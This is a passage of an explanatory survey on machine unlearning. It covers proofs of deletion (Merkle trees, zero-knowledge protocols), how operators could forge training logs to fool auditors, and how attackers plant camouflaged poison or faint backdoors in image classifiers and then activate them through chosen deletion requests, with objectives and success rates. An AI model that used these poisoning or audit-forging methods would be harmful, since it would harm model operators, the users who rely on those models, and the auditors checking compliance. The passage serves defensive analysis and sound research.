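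Requesting deletion by record number instead of uploading the data prevents people from submitting altered images, but the number alone does not prove that they are entitled to delete the record. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) therefore assumes that users log in by a separate mechanism, such as a digital signature, and that the operator honours requests only from the user to whom the record belongs. In its scheme, the operator also attaches a unique identifier to every item, so two people who supplied the same picture have distinct records. Data collected from the open web has no account attached and no record number known to the person concerned. The operator still has to search its archive for such data using a web address or an example, and then check the claim.

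### Proving that a record was included and later left out

So far, the contributor has to trust the operator about what the record contains. Publishing the whole table would let the contributor check but would expose everyone in it, and a plain list of hashes also reveals who contributed. A commitment avoids both problems. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) requires it to be hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the committed values, and binding, meaning its maker cannot later open it to different ones.

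A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, turns a commitment to a whole dataset into something each contributor can check. Take four items $x_1$ to $x_4$. The operator adds a secret random value $r_i$ to each, so that nobody can test guesses against the hashes, and computes

$$h_i = H(r_i, x_i), \qquad h_{12} = H(h_1, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3, h_4), \qquad R = H(h_{12}, h_{34}).$$

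The operator publishes only the root $R$, before training. To show the third contributor that her item is included, the operator sends her $r_3$, $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. She computes $h_3$ from her own file, combines it with $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$, combines that with $h_{12}$, and compares the result with $R$. If they match, her item was in the committed set, because otherwise the operator would have had to find two different inputs with the same hash. The number of hashes she needs grows slowly with the dataset, from two for four items to 20 for a million.

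When she asks for deletion, the operator replaces $h_3$ with a fixed value $e$ that marks an empty place, and publishes a new root:

$$R' = H\big(h_{12},\, H(e, h_4)\big).$$

She already has $h_{12}$ and $h_4$, so she can calculate the expected $R'$. A match shows that her place is empty and every other place is unchanged, so the operator has not moved her record elsewhere in the tree. If the operator deletes many items together, it can publish one intermediate root per deletion so that each contributor can check her own deletion.

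This check can miss a second copy of her picture that might have been in place 1 or 2 from the beginning, because she would see only the combined hash $h_{12}$. The roots also don't connect the list of data to the model, so an operator could delete her record from the tree and continue to serve the old model.

### Why the finished model cannot settle the question

The contributor cannot fully close the second gap by examining the model. Behavioural tests, which look for traces of her data in the model's answers, give some evidence, but Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards Reliable Forgetting* that providers could publish only the results that suggest compliance. Reading the parameters does not help either, because of a problem that Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) call forging in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*.

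Most neural networks learn from small batches of data. With step size $\eta$ and a batch of $b$ items, one training step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{b} \sum_{i=1}^{b} \nabla \ell(z_i; \theta_t).$$

Only the average gradient affects the parameters. In a model with one parameter, a pair of items with gradients 1 and 3 moves that parameter as far as a pair with gradients 1.5 and 2.5. Someone who saw only the parameters before and after the step could not tell which pair the operator had used.

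Suppose an auditor asks for the complete training log, with the parameters saved at each step and the batch used to compute the next ones. The auditor repeats each step and accepts it if the result is within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the saved parameters, since different hardware rounds numbers differently. A dishonest operator can take the genuine log, find every batch that contained the record it claims to have deleted, and replace each one with a batch that lacks the record but has almost the same average gradient. It leaves the saved parameters unchanged. The edited log then shows how the existing model could have been trained on a dataset that never contained the record.

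Large batches make the substitution easier. If $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of the update that a single random item produces, Chebyshev's inequality gives

$$P\big(\text{batch update differs from the mean by at least } \varepsilon\big) \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

As the batch size $b$ grows, all batches produce nearly the same update, so almost any batch can replace another. Thudi and colleagues tested this kind of forgery on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. To forge each step, they drew random batches from the remaining data and kept the one that reproduced the step most closely. With batches of 1,000 images, the error was about one millionth. It stayed below one ten-thousandth when they restricted the substitutes to 1,000 images, about a sixtieth of the dataset.

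An auditor might not accept such a log. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, argue that a small error is not enough, because an informed auditor will set $\varepsilon$ no higher than the differences that honest recomputation produces. They measured those differences for several kinds of network, and the errors of existing forging methods were often several orders of magnitude larger. An auditor with the operator's original hardware and software could demand no error at all, as Baluta and colleagues had proposed. Suliman and colleagues also show that infinitely many batches may produce exactly the required gradient, but that most consist of impossible data, such as pixel values outside the permitted range. They conjecture that finding a valid batch may be computationally infeasible even for simple models. *The Measure of Deception*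 (2025) proves, under an assumption about the data distribution, that the chance of drawing a forging item at random is vanishingly small.

These results weaken forging as a practical way to deceive an auditor who has the full log. Deletion still cannot be proved from the parameters alone, because the same parameters can have more than one history. Forging also remains trivial when the training set contains an exact copy of the deleted record, since the operator can swap one for the other in the log with zero error.

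Thudi and colleagues conclude that an operator can make an auditable claim only about the procedure it followed. An auditor therefore needs evidence that the operator ran a particular algorithm on particular data.

### Proving that the operator ran the procedure

A zero-knowledge proof can supply that evidence. It lets a verifier confirm that a statement about hidden data is true without seeing the data. Here, the statement is roughly that running an agreed algorithm on the committed dataset produces the committed model.

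In the protocol of Eisenhofer and colleagues, the operator publishes separate hashes of the model, the training algorithm's internal state, the list of training records and the list of deleted records after each update. It hashes each list as a chain, in which every new hash covers the previous hash and the next record. When it adds data, it proves that the new model came from the agreed training function, that the deletion list has not changed, and that none of the added records is on that list. When it deletes data, it proves that it ran the agreed unlearning function, moved the records from the training list to the deletion list, and removed nothing from the deletion list. A contributor then receives a short path through the chain that shows her record is on the deletion list. Since the proof also guarantees that the two lists share no record, hers cannot be in the training data.

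The guarantee must also hold for later updates, or the operator could delete a record in March and restore it in April. Every user must therefore check every update or trust an auditor to do so. An operator could still re-enter the deleted picture under an invented user's name, which would give it a new identifier. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave this problem open because an honest new user might supply the same picture.

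Wang and colleagues use a different arrangement. Each contributor's original dataset stays committed and fixed, and the operator adds a commitment to a row of bits, with a 1 for each record to use and a 0 for each record to ignore. Contributors check and sign the commitments that concern their data. The operator then retrains the model, and every gradient calculation takes the form

$$\frac{1}{\hat N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i \,\nabla \ell(z_i; \theta), \qquad \hat N = \sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i.$$

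A record with $b_i = 0$ contributes nothing. To stop an operator from restoring a record later, the protocol combines each new row with the previous one and keeps a 1 only where both have a 1. For example, if an earlier request on four records left $(1,1,0,1)$ and the next request deletes only the fourth record, the new row is $(1,1,1,0)$. The combined row is $(1,1,0,0)$, so the third record stays deleted. The fixed dataset also prevents the operator from adding new data during retraining. Outsiders cannot see how many records have been deleted, whereas the earlier protocol reveals this through its growing list of deletions.

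Wang and colleagues also try to prevent forging. An operator that can choose its own batches may assemble ones that imitate the deleted data. With 1,024 records and batches of ten, the operator has about $3 \times 10^{23}$ possible batches to choose from. Wang and colleagues propose drawing the batches with a verifiable random function, which outputs an unpredictable number and a proof that the operator did not pick it. That leaves about 103 batches in each pass through the data, none chosen by the operator.

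Random batches do not help if the retained data contains a near-duplicate of the deleted record, because the near-duplicate will be used in training anyway. The operator then has to prove, for each retained record in a batch, whether its gradient lies within a set distance of the deleted record's gradient. Wang and colleagues can detect near-duplicates this way but have not settled what to do with them. Deleting them may violate the rights of whoever supplied them, and a malicious contributor could use a rule requiring deletion to remove other people's data.

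All of this works so far only on very small models, as the published timings show.

| Task | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenhofer and colleagues: train a linear regression on 100 records | 4 min 32 s | 1 min 36 s |
| The same model: delete 10 records by retraining | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
| The same model: delete 10 records by subtracting their stored updates | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
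| The same model: delete 10 records by gradient ascent | 53 s | 20 s |
| Eisenhofer and colleagues: train a network with four hidden neurons on 100 records | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |
| Wang and colleagues: one training step on 50 records, network with four hidden neurons | 0.94 s | 0.2 s |

Neither network has more than about fifty parameters. The largest real dataset that Eisenhofer and colleagues tried had 554 records with six features each, and the proof of training a linear regression on it took 13 minutes and 36 seconds. The much shorter time in the last row covers a single step. Proving time grows in proportion to the number of steps, so a run of 100,000 steps would take about 26 hours even for that small network. Wang and colleagues also used a proof system that needs a trusted setup, a preparatory calculation with secret values that would let anyone who held them fabricate proofs.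 Language models have billions of parameters, and these results give no reason to expect that an operator could soon produce such a proof for one.

Of the deletion methods in the table, gradient ascent takes the least computation to prove, but the proof shows only that the operator ran it. The proof remains valid even if gradient ascent leaves traces of the record in the model or damages the model's other abilities. The protocols of Wang and of Eisenhofer are therefore most informative when the agreed procedure is full retraining, which requires the most computation from the operator.

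For an operator worried about hostile requests, the parts of these designs that need fewer resources are probably more useful than the proofs. Unique identifiers, a login, a published Merkle root and an append-only list of deletions are practical at any scale. They let both sides establish later what the dataset contained and which requests the operator carried out.

### Copies of another contributor's data

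An attacker can also create the kind of near-duplicates that Wang and colleagues identify as a problem. *Data Duplication* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who copies part of another contributor's data, gets the copies into the training set and later asks the operator to delete them. The attacker might, for example, add the copies to a public dataset that the operator downloads. The originals stay in the training set throughout.

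In ordinary unlearning, the attacker mainly aims to discredit the operator. After the deletion, the attacker tests the model on the deleted copies, finds that it still recognises them, and accuses the operator of ignoring the request. With some unlearning methods, the deletion can also ruin the model.

An operator that removes duplicates before training, or refuses requests that concern them, would stop exact copies. Ye and colleagues therefore train a network to produce near-copies. Given an original image $x_V$, it generates an image $x_A$ that minimises

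$$\lVert E(x_A) - E(x_V) \rVert_1 - \lambda\, \lVert x_A - x_V \rVert_1 .$$

$E$ is a publicly available image classifier, cut off at an intermediate layer so that it outputs the image's features. The first term keeps those features similar, and the second makes the pixels differ. The attacker needs no access to the operator's model.

Most of the image experiments used 600 copied records from CIFAR-10 or SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. To test whether the model had forgotten the copies, Ye and colleagues marked them with a trigger that made the model predict a chosen class. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 99.98% of the copies before the operator deleted them and retrained the model from scratch, and on 99.96% afterward.

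By the formal definition of unlearning, the operator did nothing wrong, although Ye and colleagues describe this as a failure of the gold-standard method. The operator removed the requested records, and the new model learned the same thing from the originals, which the operator was entitled to keep. The test also exaggerates what an attacker could show, because the researchers had put the same trigger into the victim's originals, which an attacker who can only add data could not do. In a fairer run without triggers, the retrained model classified 72.2% of the deleted records correctly, against 67.8% of ordinary test images. That gap is suggestive but would be weak evidence that the operator was dishonest.

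The damage to the model depended on the unlearning method. Fisher forgetting, which adds random noise to the parameters according to their importance for the deleted data, changed little. Relabelling, which trains the model on the deleted records with random wrong labels, reduced test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 68.1% to 9.8% with exact copies and 10.4% with near-copies, about the level of random guessing. The main comparison has no run where relabelling removed records without duplicates, so it does not show how much of the collapse was due to duplication. In a later test with near-copies, test accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 65.6% with brief further training on the retained data. An operator who adds this step to relabelling would probably avoid the worst outcome.

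Other settings may be more exposed. In federated learning, a malicious client can submit a near-copy of the shared model as its own contribution and then ask the server to forget it. In a test on handwritten digits, unlearning that contribution with gradient ascent reduced the shared model's accuracy from 98.2% to 43.1%, even with a duplicate check. Ye and colleagues also copied a training environment for a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and reward. When the agent unlearned an exact copy, its average reward in the original environment fell from 53.6 to about 42.

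De-duplication gave only partial protection. The operator compared image features using a different public classifier from the attacker's. Comparing features should suit near-copies, which were built to have similar features, but it caught only about half of them, though it recognised exact copies reliably. Even when the operator refused requests it recognised as duplicates, relabelling left test accuracy at 12.5% under the near-copy attack.

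Ye and colleagues then let the operator respond to a detected copy by removing the matching original as well. When the operator found half of the copies and retrained, the model scored 75.9% on the deleted records and 68.8% on test images. When they assumed perfect detection, the scores were 69.5% and 67.7%, too close for the attacker to make a convincing accusation. But this defence deletes the victim's data at the attacker's request, so an attacker could remove a competitor's records from a model by copying them first. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that in their reinforcement-learning experiments, the same response helped the attacker degrade the agent in the victim's environment.

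An operator can answer the accusation better if it has linked the near-copies and recorded who supplied each one and when it arrived. It can then delete the attacker's copy, keep the original and show an auditor why the model still recognises the picture. It should not show the requester, because confirming that an original remains would reveal that the other contributor's data is in the training set. Arrival times are only partial evidence of ownership, because an attacker may submit a copy of someone's published photograph before a web crawler reaches the original.

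### Identity checks and refusals under the GDPR

Ye and colleagues first assume that the operator refuses every request concerning a duplicate, which would be legally risky in Europe. The woman in the photograph may ask for it to be deleted however many copies exist and whoever uploaded them. Article 12 of the GDPR sets out how an operator must handle such requests and gives it only limited grounds for refusing them.

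The operator may ask for more information to confirm a person's identity only if it has reasonable doubts. CNIL sets the same condition for requiring proof that the data belong to the requester. There is usually little reason to doubt a contributor who logs in to the account that supplied the data. If an unknown sender asks for 300 pictures that the operator's records link to someone else's account, the operator has a documented reason to ask questions. If the operator can show that it cannot identify the person in its data, it may decline to act unless the person supplies details that make identification possible.

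Handling a request is normally free. The operator may charge a reasonable fee or refuse if a request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", in particular because it is repetitive, but must demonstrate this. The deletion status is useful evidence because it can show that the same person has already made three requests about a record that is gone. One large request is harder to describe as excessive if the requester supplied the records. Article 12 does not list harm to a model as a ground for refusal.

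An operator that refuses a deletion request must tell the requester why within one month and explain how to complain to a data protection authority or go to court. If it uses the two-month extension, it must tell the requester about the delay within the first month. These periods are long enough to examine a suspicious request by hand or test its effect on a copy of the model, so the law does not force an operator to run unlearning automatically as soon as a request arrives.

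A recital of the GDPR states that organisations should not retain personal data solely to be able to react to potential requests. An operator that keeps names, hashes and upload times therefore needs another reason, such as security or demonstrating compliance, and should erase any data that reason does not cover.

These duties apply only to personal data. A company that supplied photographs of road signs has whatever deletion rights its contract gives it. The operator can write stricter checks into that contract, such as requiring a signed request or limiting how many records the company may withdraw at once.

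### Harmful data with a perfect record

Suppose an attacker opens an account in her own name and uploads 300 pictures, 100 of them poison and 200 camouflage that hides the poison. The operator records the hash, supplier and time of each and includes all 300 in its Merkle tree. Months later, she asks the operator to delete the 200 camouflage pictures, which she identifies by record number. She supplied them, they were in the training set, and no one else has a copy. The operator retrains without them, and the new model contains a working backdoor, even though the operator could, for a small enough model, publish a valid zero-knowledge proof that it retrained correctly.

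None of these steps creates a false entry that the operator could find. Wang and colleagues recognise that contributors may submit altered data or request deletions to harm a model, but their proofs cover only the operator's calculations. The commitment fixes the 100 poison pictures in the dataset just as it does everyone else's. Once someone has discovered the backdoor, the operator can use the supplier field to find everything else that came from the same account. If the attacker spread her uploads over fifty accounts, however, that search would find only a few of them.

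## Judging requests to delete genuine training data

The attacker with 100 poison pictures and 200 camouflage pictures passes every authenticity check because nothing in her request is false. To stop her, the operator has to judge how the deletion will affect the model. Published attacks of this kind differ in what the attacker must plant before training, and that largely determines which defences could work.

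### Camouflaged poisoning

*Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) introduced the attack, which it describes in four steps. The attacker adds a poison set $S_{po}$ and a camouflage set $S_{ca}$ to the clean data $S_{cl}$. The operator trains on all three, and the model behaves as if it had seen only the clean data. The attacker then asks the operator to delete $S_{ca}$. The operator retrains on the remaining data, and the new model gives one target image, which was never in the training data, a wrong label chosen by the attacker.

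One example is a social media platform that filters images automatically. An attacker prepares the filter so that it lets through a damaging picture of a politician, then requests the deletion shortly before an election. The attacker can choose when the attack takes effect, whereas ordinary poison takes effect as soon as the operator deploys the model.

The cancellation is easiest to see in a model with two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, and the linear loss $\ell = -y f(x;\theta)$. For each poison item $(x, y)$ the attacker adds the same picture with the opposite label. The two losses sum to

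$$-y f(x;\theta) + y f(x;\theta) = 0$$

for every value of $\theta$, so the pair has no effect on training. Deleting the second item gives the first its full effect. An operator could easily find identical pictures with opposite labels, though, and the cancellation is exact only for this loss.

For neural networks, Di and colleagues start from correctly labelled photographs and change each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, which a human inspector would hardly notice. Suppose the target is a picture of a cat that the attacker wants the model to call a horse. The poison consists of $P$ horse photographs, with small changes $\Delta_i$ chosen so that

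$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla \ell(x_i + \Delta_i, \text{horse};\theta) \;\approx\; \nabla \ell(x_{\text{target}}, \text{horse};\theta).$$

Training on these horse photographs moves the parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the target with the wrong label. The camouflage consists of cat photographs that satisfy the same condition with "cat" in place of "horse". No set of small changes can satisfy the condition for every $\theta$, so the attacker matches only the directions of the gradients, and only for a single model. The attacker needs gradients from a similar trained model to do this, which someone with access to the training data could produce.

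On CIFAR-10, Di and colleagues used 300 poison and 300 camouflage images and ran the attack five times on each of six networks. The attack is complete only if the camouflage hides the poison before the deletion and the deletion then activates it.

| Network | Poison worked after deletion | Camouflage had hidden it | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 5 of 5 | 4 of those 5 | 4 of 5 |
| VGG-16 | 4 of 5 | 3 of those 4 | 3 of 5 |
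| ResNet-18 | 4 of 5 | 3 of those 4 | 3 of 5 |
| ResNet-34 | 4 of 5 | 2 of those 4 | 2 of 5 |
| ResNet-50 | 4 of 5 | 1 of those 4 | 1 of 5 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3 of 5 | 1 of those 3 | 1 of 5 |

Five runs are too few to rank the networks. On Imagenette and Imagewoof, two ten-class subsets of ImageNet, the poison worked in 25% to 50% of runs, although the attacker had altered about 13% of the training images.

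The low rates are only partly reassuring, because an attacker can test several sets on their own computer and submit only one that worked. If one attempt in five succeeds, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. This strategy assumes that a set that works on the attacker's computer also works on the operator's model. Di and colleagues found that the attack could transfer between different networks, but they did only three runs for each pair.

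Their attack affects one image, and it weakened when they spread the same amount of poison over several targets. *ReVeil* (2025) describes a version that plants a backdoor, which lets the attacker misdirect any input by adding the trigger. The attacker prepares the poison and camouflage offline, without access to the model, and relies on the camouflage to pass the provider's poisoning checks after training.

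### Why retraining from scratch does not help

In the main experiments of Di and colleagues, the operator uses exact unlearning. When the forget set is $S_{ca}$, the retain set is $S_{cl} \cup S_{po}$, so even perfect unlearning produces a model trained on the poison. The closer an approximate method comes to this result, the more reliably it should activate the poison.

Di and colleagues tested one approximate method, amnesiac unlearning, in which the operator stores every parameter update during training and later subtracts those that came from batches containing deleted items. The poison worked in two runs out of five. The resulting models were about 15 percentage points less accurate than a model trained on clean data, which an operator would notice. With retraining, the operator would see no such loss of accuracy. A ResNet-18 scored 81.8% with both sets in the training data and 81.9%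 after the deletion.

An operator who finds and removes only part of the poison before retraining faces the same difficulty. Schoepf (2024) reports in *Potion* that full retraining repaired only 40.68% of the poisoned behaviour in such a case, because the new model learned the trigger again from the undiscovered items.

### Backdoors that a deletion strengthens

An attacker can also do without camouflage by planting a backdoor too weak to attract attention and strengthening it later. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning*, put a faint trigger on between 0.5% and 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, all from the class they wanted the trigger to produce, and left the labels correct. After training, their attacker looks for the most useful subset of its own contributions to delete by minimising

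$$\alpha \sum \ell\big(f_u(x), y\big) + \beta \sum \ell\big(f_u(x+\tau), y_t\big) + \gamma\, |D_f|.$$

Here $f_u$ is the model after unlearning, $x+\tau$ is an image with the trigger added, and $y_t$ is the class the attacker wants. The first term preserves accuracy on ordinary images, the second makes the model classify triggered images as $y_t$, and the third keeps the request small. Gradient methods can't be applied directly because each image is either in the request or not. The attacker therefore gives each image a weight between 0 and 1, optimises the weights, and requests the images whose weights end above 0.5.

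The table shows how often the trigger produced the chosen class when the operator unlearned with a single gradient-ascent step. The attacker had supplied a tenth or half of the training data.

| Share of training data poisoned | Before deletion | After, attacker supplied 10% | After, attacker supplied 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 23.0% | 45.0% | 71.4% |
| 0.75% | 31.0% | 54.3% | 80.8% |
| 1% | 37.4% | 58.4% | 86.3% |

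Deleting the same number of images at random left the success rate between 13% and 31%, so the choice of images mattered. The requests covered 800 to 3,200 images, or 1.6% to 6.4% of the training set. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from about 90% to 86–88% when the attacker had supplied a tenth of the data, and to 73–79% when it had supplied half.

The attack also beat random deletion against SISA, the sharded form of exact unlearning, but only with 3% poison and when the attacker had the shard models and knew which shards held its data.

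A backdoor that already works a quarter of the time might be found before the deletion request. In *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*, Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P. (2025) try to hide a stronger backdoor by linking its trigger to two classes. The attacker places the trigger on images of the target class and of a second class, again with correct labels, so the model cannot tell which class the trigger indicates. The attacker then requests the deletion of unaltered images of the second class. Unlearning weakens the model's link between the trigger and that class, but the link to the target class remains.

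| Dataset | Before deletion | Gradient ascent | Random relabelling | Fisher forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 27.7% | 47.6% | 60.1% | 88.2% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 26.5% | 84.3% | 69.1% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 28.3% | 78.6% | 78.6% | 92.7% |
| STL-10 | 27.4% | 84.1% | 59.2% | 91.7% |

The success rate rose in every case, and two other methods gave rates between 67.9% and 94.2%. The size of the increase on CIFAR-10 is uncertain, because the same paper reports a rate of 39.1% before deletion in a separate experiment.

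Arazzi and colleagues call this a clean attack because the deleted images are unaltered, but the attacker still poisons about 5% of the training data. They did not test retraining, which would probably weaken the attack because the poisoned images of the second class would stay in the training set with their original labels and still conflict with the backdoor. The approximate methods seem to help the attacker by forgetting too much. Fisher forgetting reduced accuracy on the deleted images to 0% on all four datasets, although deleting some photographs of cats should not stop a model from recognising cats.

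### Choosing what to delete without planting anything

Liu and colleagues also describe an attacker who contributes only ordinary images. After training, this attacker searches jointly for a forget set and a faint pattern that will work as a trigger once the operator has deleted the images. In one test, an attacker who had supplied a tenth of CIFAR-10 requested the deletion of 2.1% of the training set. After the deletion, the model assigned 72.3% of test images with the pattern to the attacker's chosen class, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 91.0% to 87.1%. An attacker who had supplied half of the data reached 92.3%, but accuracy fell to 78.9%.

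It is unclear how much of this success was due to the deletion. The comparison run, in which the pattern worked 1.8% of the time, used a random pattern as well as random deletions. Optimised patterns can mislead networks that have unlearned nothing, and Liu and colleagues do not report how well theirs worked on the model before the deletion. The attacker in these runs could also read the model's parameters. When the attacker had to work from an imitation built by querying the model, success ranged from 22.3% to 64.8%.

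*Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by using no trigger. Its attacker tries to make the model misclassify one chosen, unaltered input by requesting the deletion of selected genuine records. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded in 74% to 82% of attempts against four approximate methods, compared with 4% to 10% for random deletions. Against SISA, an exact method, it succeeded in 67% of attempts, compared with 13% for random deletions. The choice of which genuine records to delete can therefore change a model's answers even under exact unlearning. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that some randomly drawn forget sets were far more harmful than others.

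On a dataset of health survey responses about diabetes, attacks on SISA produced the attacker's chosen answer in 74% of attempts, but random deletions produced it in 47%. Much of that success may come from ordinary variation between training runs. Zhao and colleagues also found that the same deletions often misdirected inputs similar to the target. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was still 85% across a group of 50 similar images. Deletions did more damage where the training data contained few similar records to replace the deleted ones.

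Even unoptimised deletions can do harm if they all come from one group. Zhao and colleagues randomly removed records of white defendants, the minority in the COMPAS dataset of criminal defendants, and this widened the gap in the model's treatment of black and white defendants. People who withdraw together for honest reasons could produce the same effect.

In Zhao and colleagues' sequential attack, the attacker owns no training data but can tamper with other people's requests as they arrive. The attacker can slightly alter a record that someone wants to add, or turn a deletion into a small modification so that the record stays in the training set. The attacker sees each request only once, so must decide immediately whether to interfere. Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy that makes these decisions. Across 300 requests, the policy moved the model's parameters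 steadily towards those of the attacker's target model, while random tampering did not. They measured the distance between parameters, not harm to users. Signatures on uploads and deletion requests should prevent this attack, because the operator could detect changes made after the sender signed.

### Choosing the target after training

In the attack by Di and colleagues, the attacker has to choose a target before making the poison. *Flexible, Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction with an attack called DDPA. The attacker contributes several groups of data, each of which would push the model's parameters in a known direction if the operator deleted it. Once the model is in use, the attacker picks a target and requests the deletions that push the parameters towards it.

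A constructed example with two parameters shows the idea. Suppose that deleting one unit of each of three groups pushes the parameters by

$$v_1 = (1, 0), \qquad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

To move the parameters by $(0,1)$, the attacker deletes 0.58 units of the first group and 1.15 units of the second. The attacker can move them in any other direction by deleting from at most two of the groups. Vectors equally spaced around a centre in this way form a regular simplex, and covering $n$ dimensions takes $n+1$ groups. A network has millions of parameters, so an attacker with a few groups can move it in only a small fraction of the possible directions. The experiments therefore support the claim that DDPA can reach arbitrary targets more than the geometry does.

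The attack also depends on deletions moving the parameters as planned. Zhou and colleagues make this more likely by building the groups around data points where the loss is close to convex. Their attacker needs to know the model's architecture and its parameters at some checkpoint, but doesn't need access to other people's training data.

On CIFAR-100, with 5% of the training data deleted, the attack's success rate rose from 0% to 88–92% under five unlearning methods, including SISA. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by four to six points. Zhou and colleagues also ran nine earlier attacks under the same conditions, and DDPA beat the best of them by only one to three points under each unlearning method. DDPA's main advantage is its flexibility across targets. When the other attacks had to divide their poison among as many as 20 possible targets, their success rate fell to as little as 5.9%,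 while DDPA's reached 88.3%.

### Withdrawing useful data

The attacker in the experiments of Ma and colleagues contributes data that improves the model, then withdraws exactly what it supplied. It prepares the data by dataset condensation, a technique that compresses a large collection into a few synthetic images. Given a known collection $T$ and a network $\varphi$ that extracts features, the attacker adjusts a small set $M$ to minimise

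$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T}\varphi(x) - \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\varphi(m) \right\rVert^2 ,$$

averaged over many versions of the network. The average features of the few images then match those of the whole collection. On CIFAR-10, the attacker made ten images for each class, a total of 0.2% of the training data. The model's test accuracy was 89.5% before any deletion.

| Unlearning method | Accuracy after deleting ordinary images | After deleting condensed images |
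|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 89.4% | 69.8% |
| First-order update | 89.3% | 67.4% |
| Second-order update | 89.6% | 57.5% |
| Amnesiac unlearning | 86.0% | 10.3% |

These figures assume that the attacker could condense the entire training set, for instance with the help of a dishonest developer. When the attacker knew only 2% of it, gradient ascent on the condensed images still reduced accuracy to 77.8%. An attacker with none of the operator's data can condense a related public dataset, but the effect may be smaller. On Tiny-ImageNet, condensed CIFAR-10 images reduced accuracy to 68.3% under gradient ascent, compared with 74.3% for ordinary images.

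Exact unlearning should defeat this attack. A model trained without the condensed images scored 89.7%, about the same as the model trained with them, because the other 50,000 images contain the same information. Approximate methods reduce accuracy when they remove features that the condensed images share with other people's images. Ma and colleagues did not let the operator train further on retained data after unlearning. An operator that keeps its training data could probably recover some of the lost accuracy by doing so.

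### Screening contributions before training

Operators can look for poison before a deletion request arrives, and researchers have tested this defence more often than any other. Ma and colleagues ran five detectors on CIFAR-10. The detectors found between 57.5% and 100% of the images from three ordinary backdoor attacks, but none of the condensed images, which have correct labels and features typical of their class. Two detectors also failed to find the backdoor of Liu and colleagues.

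Arazzi and colleagues tried three defences against their attack, with Fisher forgetting as the deletion method. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small pattern that sends every input to one class, never identified the true target class. Cognitive Distillation, which isolates the part of an image that determines the model's answer, removed some of the poison but left the attack's success rate above 83%. I-BAU, which trains the model to ignore small changes it is unusually sensitive to, worked best. It reduced the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 92.7% to 59.4%, still well above the rate before deletion.

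Zhou and colleagues report more encouraging results for the older attacks. They applied three detectors that give a whole model an anomaly score. Six of the nine older attacks, including those of Di, Liu and Ma, crossed the usual threshold on at least one detector, but DDPA did not cross it on any.

Di and colleagues argue that filters based on image features would miss their poison because its features resemble those of clean images, but their evidence is measurements from one successful attack, and they did not run a filter. They accept that a later defence against the technique they used to make the poison might also work against their attack. Randomly flipping and slightly rotating the training images, a routine measure, may have helped the attacker. The poison then worked in 60% of runs instead of all of them, but the camouflage hid it every time instead of in 20% of cases, so the share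 of complete attacks rose from 20% to 60%.

Screening data at intake doesn't restrict anyone's right to delete it later, but screening cannot stop an attacker who contributes ordinary data and then chooses harmful deletions.

### Setting aside the contributor's other data

If the operator responds to a request to delete 200 camouflage pictures by deleting all 300 pictures from that account and retraining from scratch, the new model cannot contain the backdoor, because the poison is deleted too. The same reasoning applies to the poison used by Liu and Arazzi. Deleting everything also prevents the attacker from choosing which data to remove, which selective attacks depend on. It helps against DDPA because the three vectors in the example sum to zero, so deleting equal amounts of every group would leave the parameters unchanged. It does not stop Ma's attacker, who withdraws everything anyway.

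This is an inference from how the attacks work, which Di and colleagues did not test. It also misses an attacker who uploads the poison from one account and the camouflage from another, then requests deletion only from the second.

An all-or-nothing rule would seriously burden honest people. Someone who wants one embarrassing photograph removed may be happy for the operator to keep the other forty, and the GDPR's grounds for erasure do not require her to give up the rest. But her right to erasure does not oblige the operator to train on the photographs that remain. The operator can delete the one she named, keep the others in storage, and leave them out of the next training run until it has examined them. A contract might oblige the operator to use a supplier's data, but an individual contributor will rarely have one.

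Setting aside a requester's remaining data can then harm the model. If people from a small group make more deletion requests than others, doing so could worsen the kind of disparity that Zhao and colleagues measured. An operator could limit the harm by setting data aside only when a request covers an unusual share of an account, or when the remaining items came from the same upload as the deleted ones.

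### Trial deletion on a copy

In a trial deletion, the operator carries out the request on a copy of the model and tests the copy before releasing it. Ma and colleagues propose part of this, an alarm for sharp drops in validation accuracy after unlearning, but they did not build one. Their results suggest that it would catch their attack, since gradient ascent on 100 condensed images lowered accuracy by about 20 points, while the same procedure on 100 ordinary images barely lowered it.

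It is important to compare the copy with one that has undergone an ordinary deletion of the same size, because approximate methods often do some damage even then. In Liu and colleagues' attack without poison, accuracy was 87.1% after the chosen deletions and 89.3% after random ones. The sampling error on 10,000 test images is about 0.3 points, so an operator could measure this 2.2-point gap, but would need to know how much accuracy varies between random deletions before treating it as suspicious.

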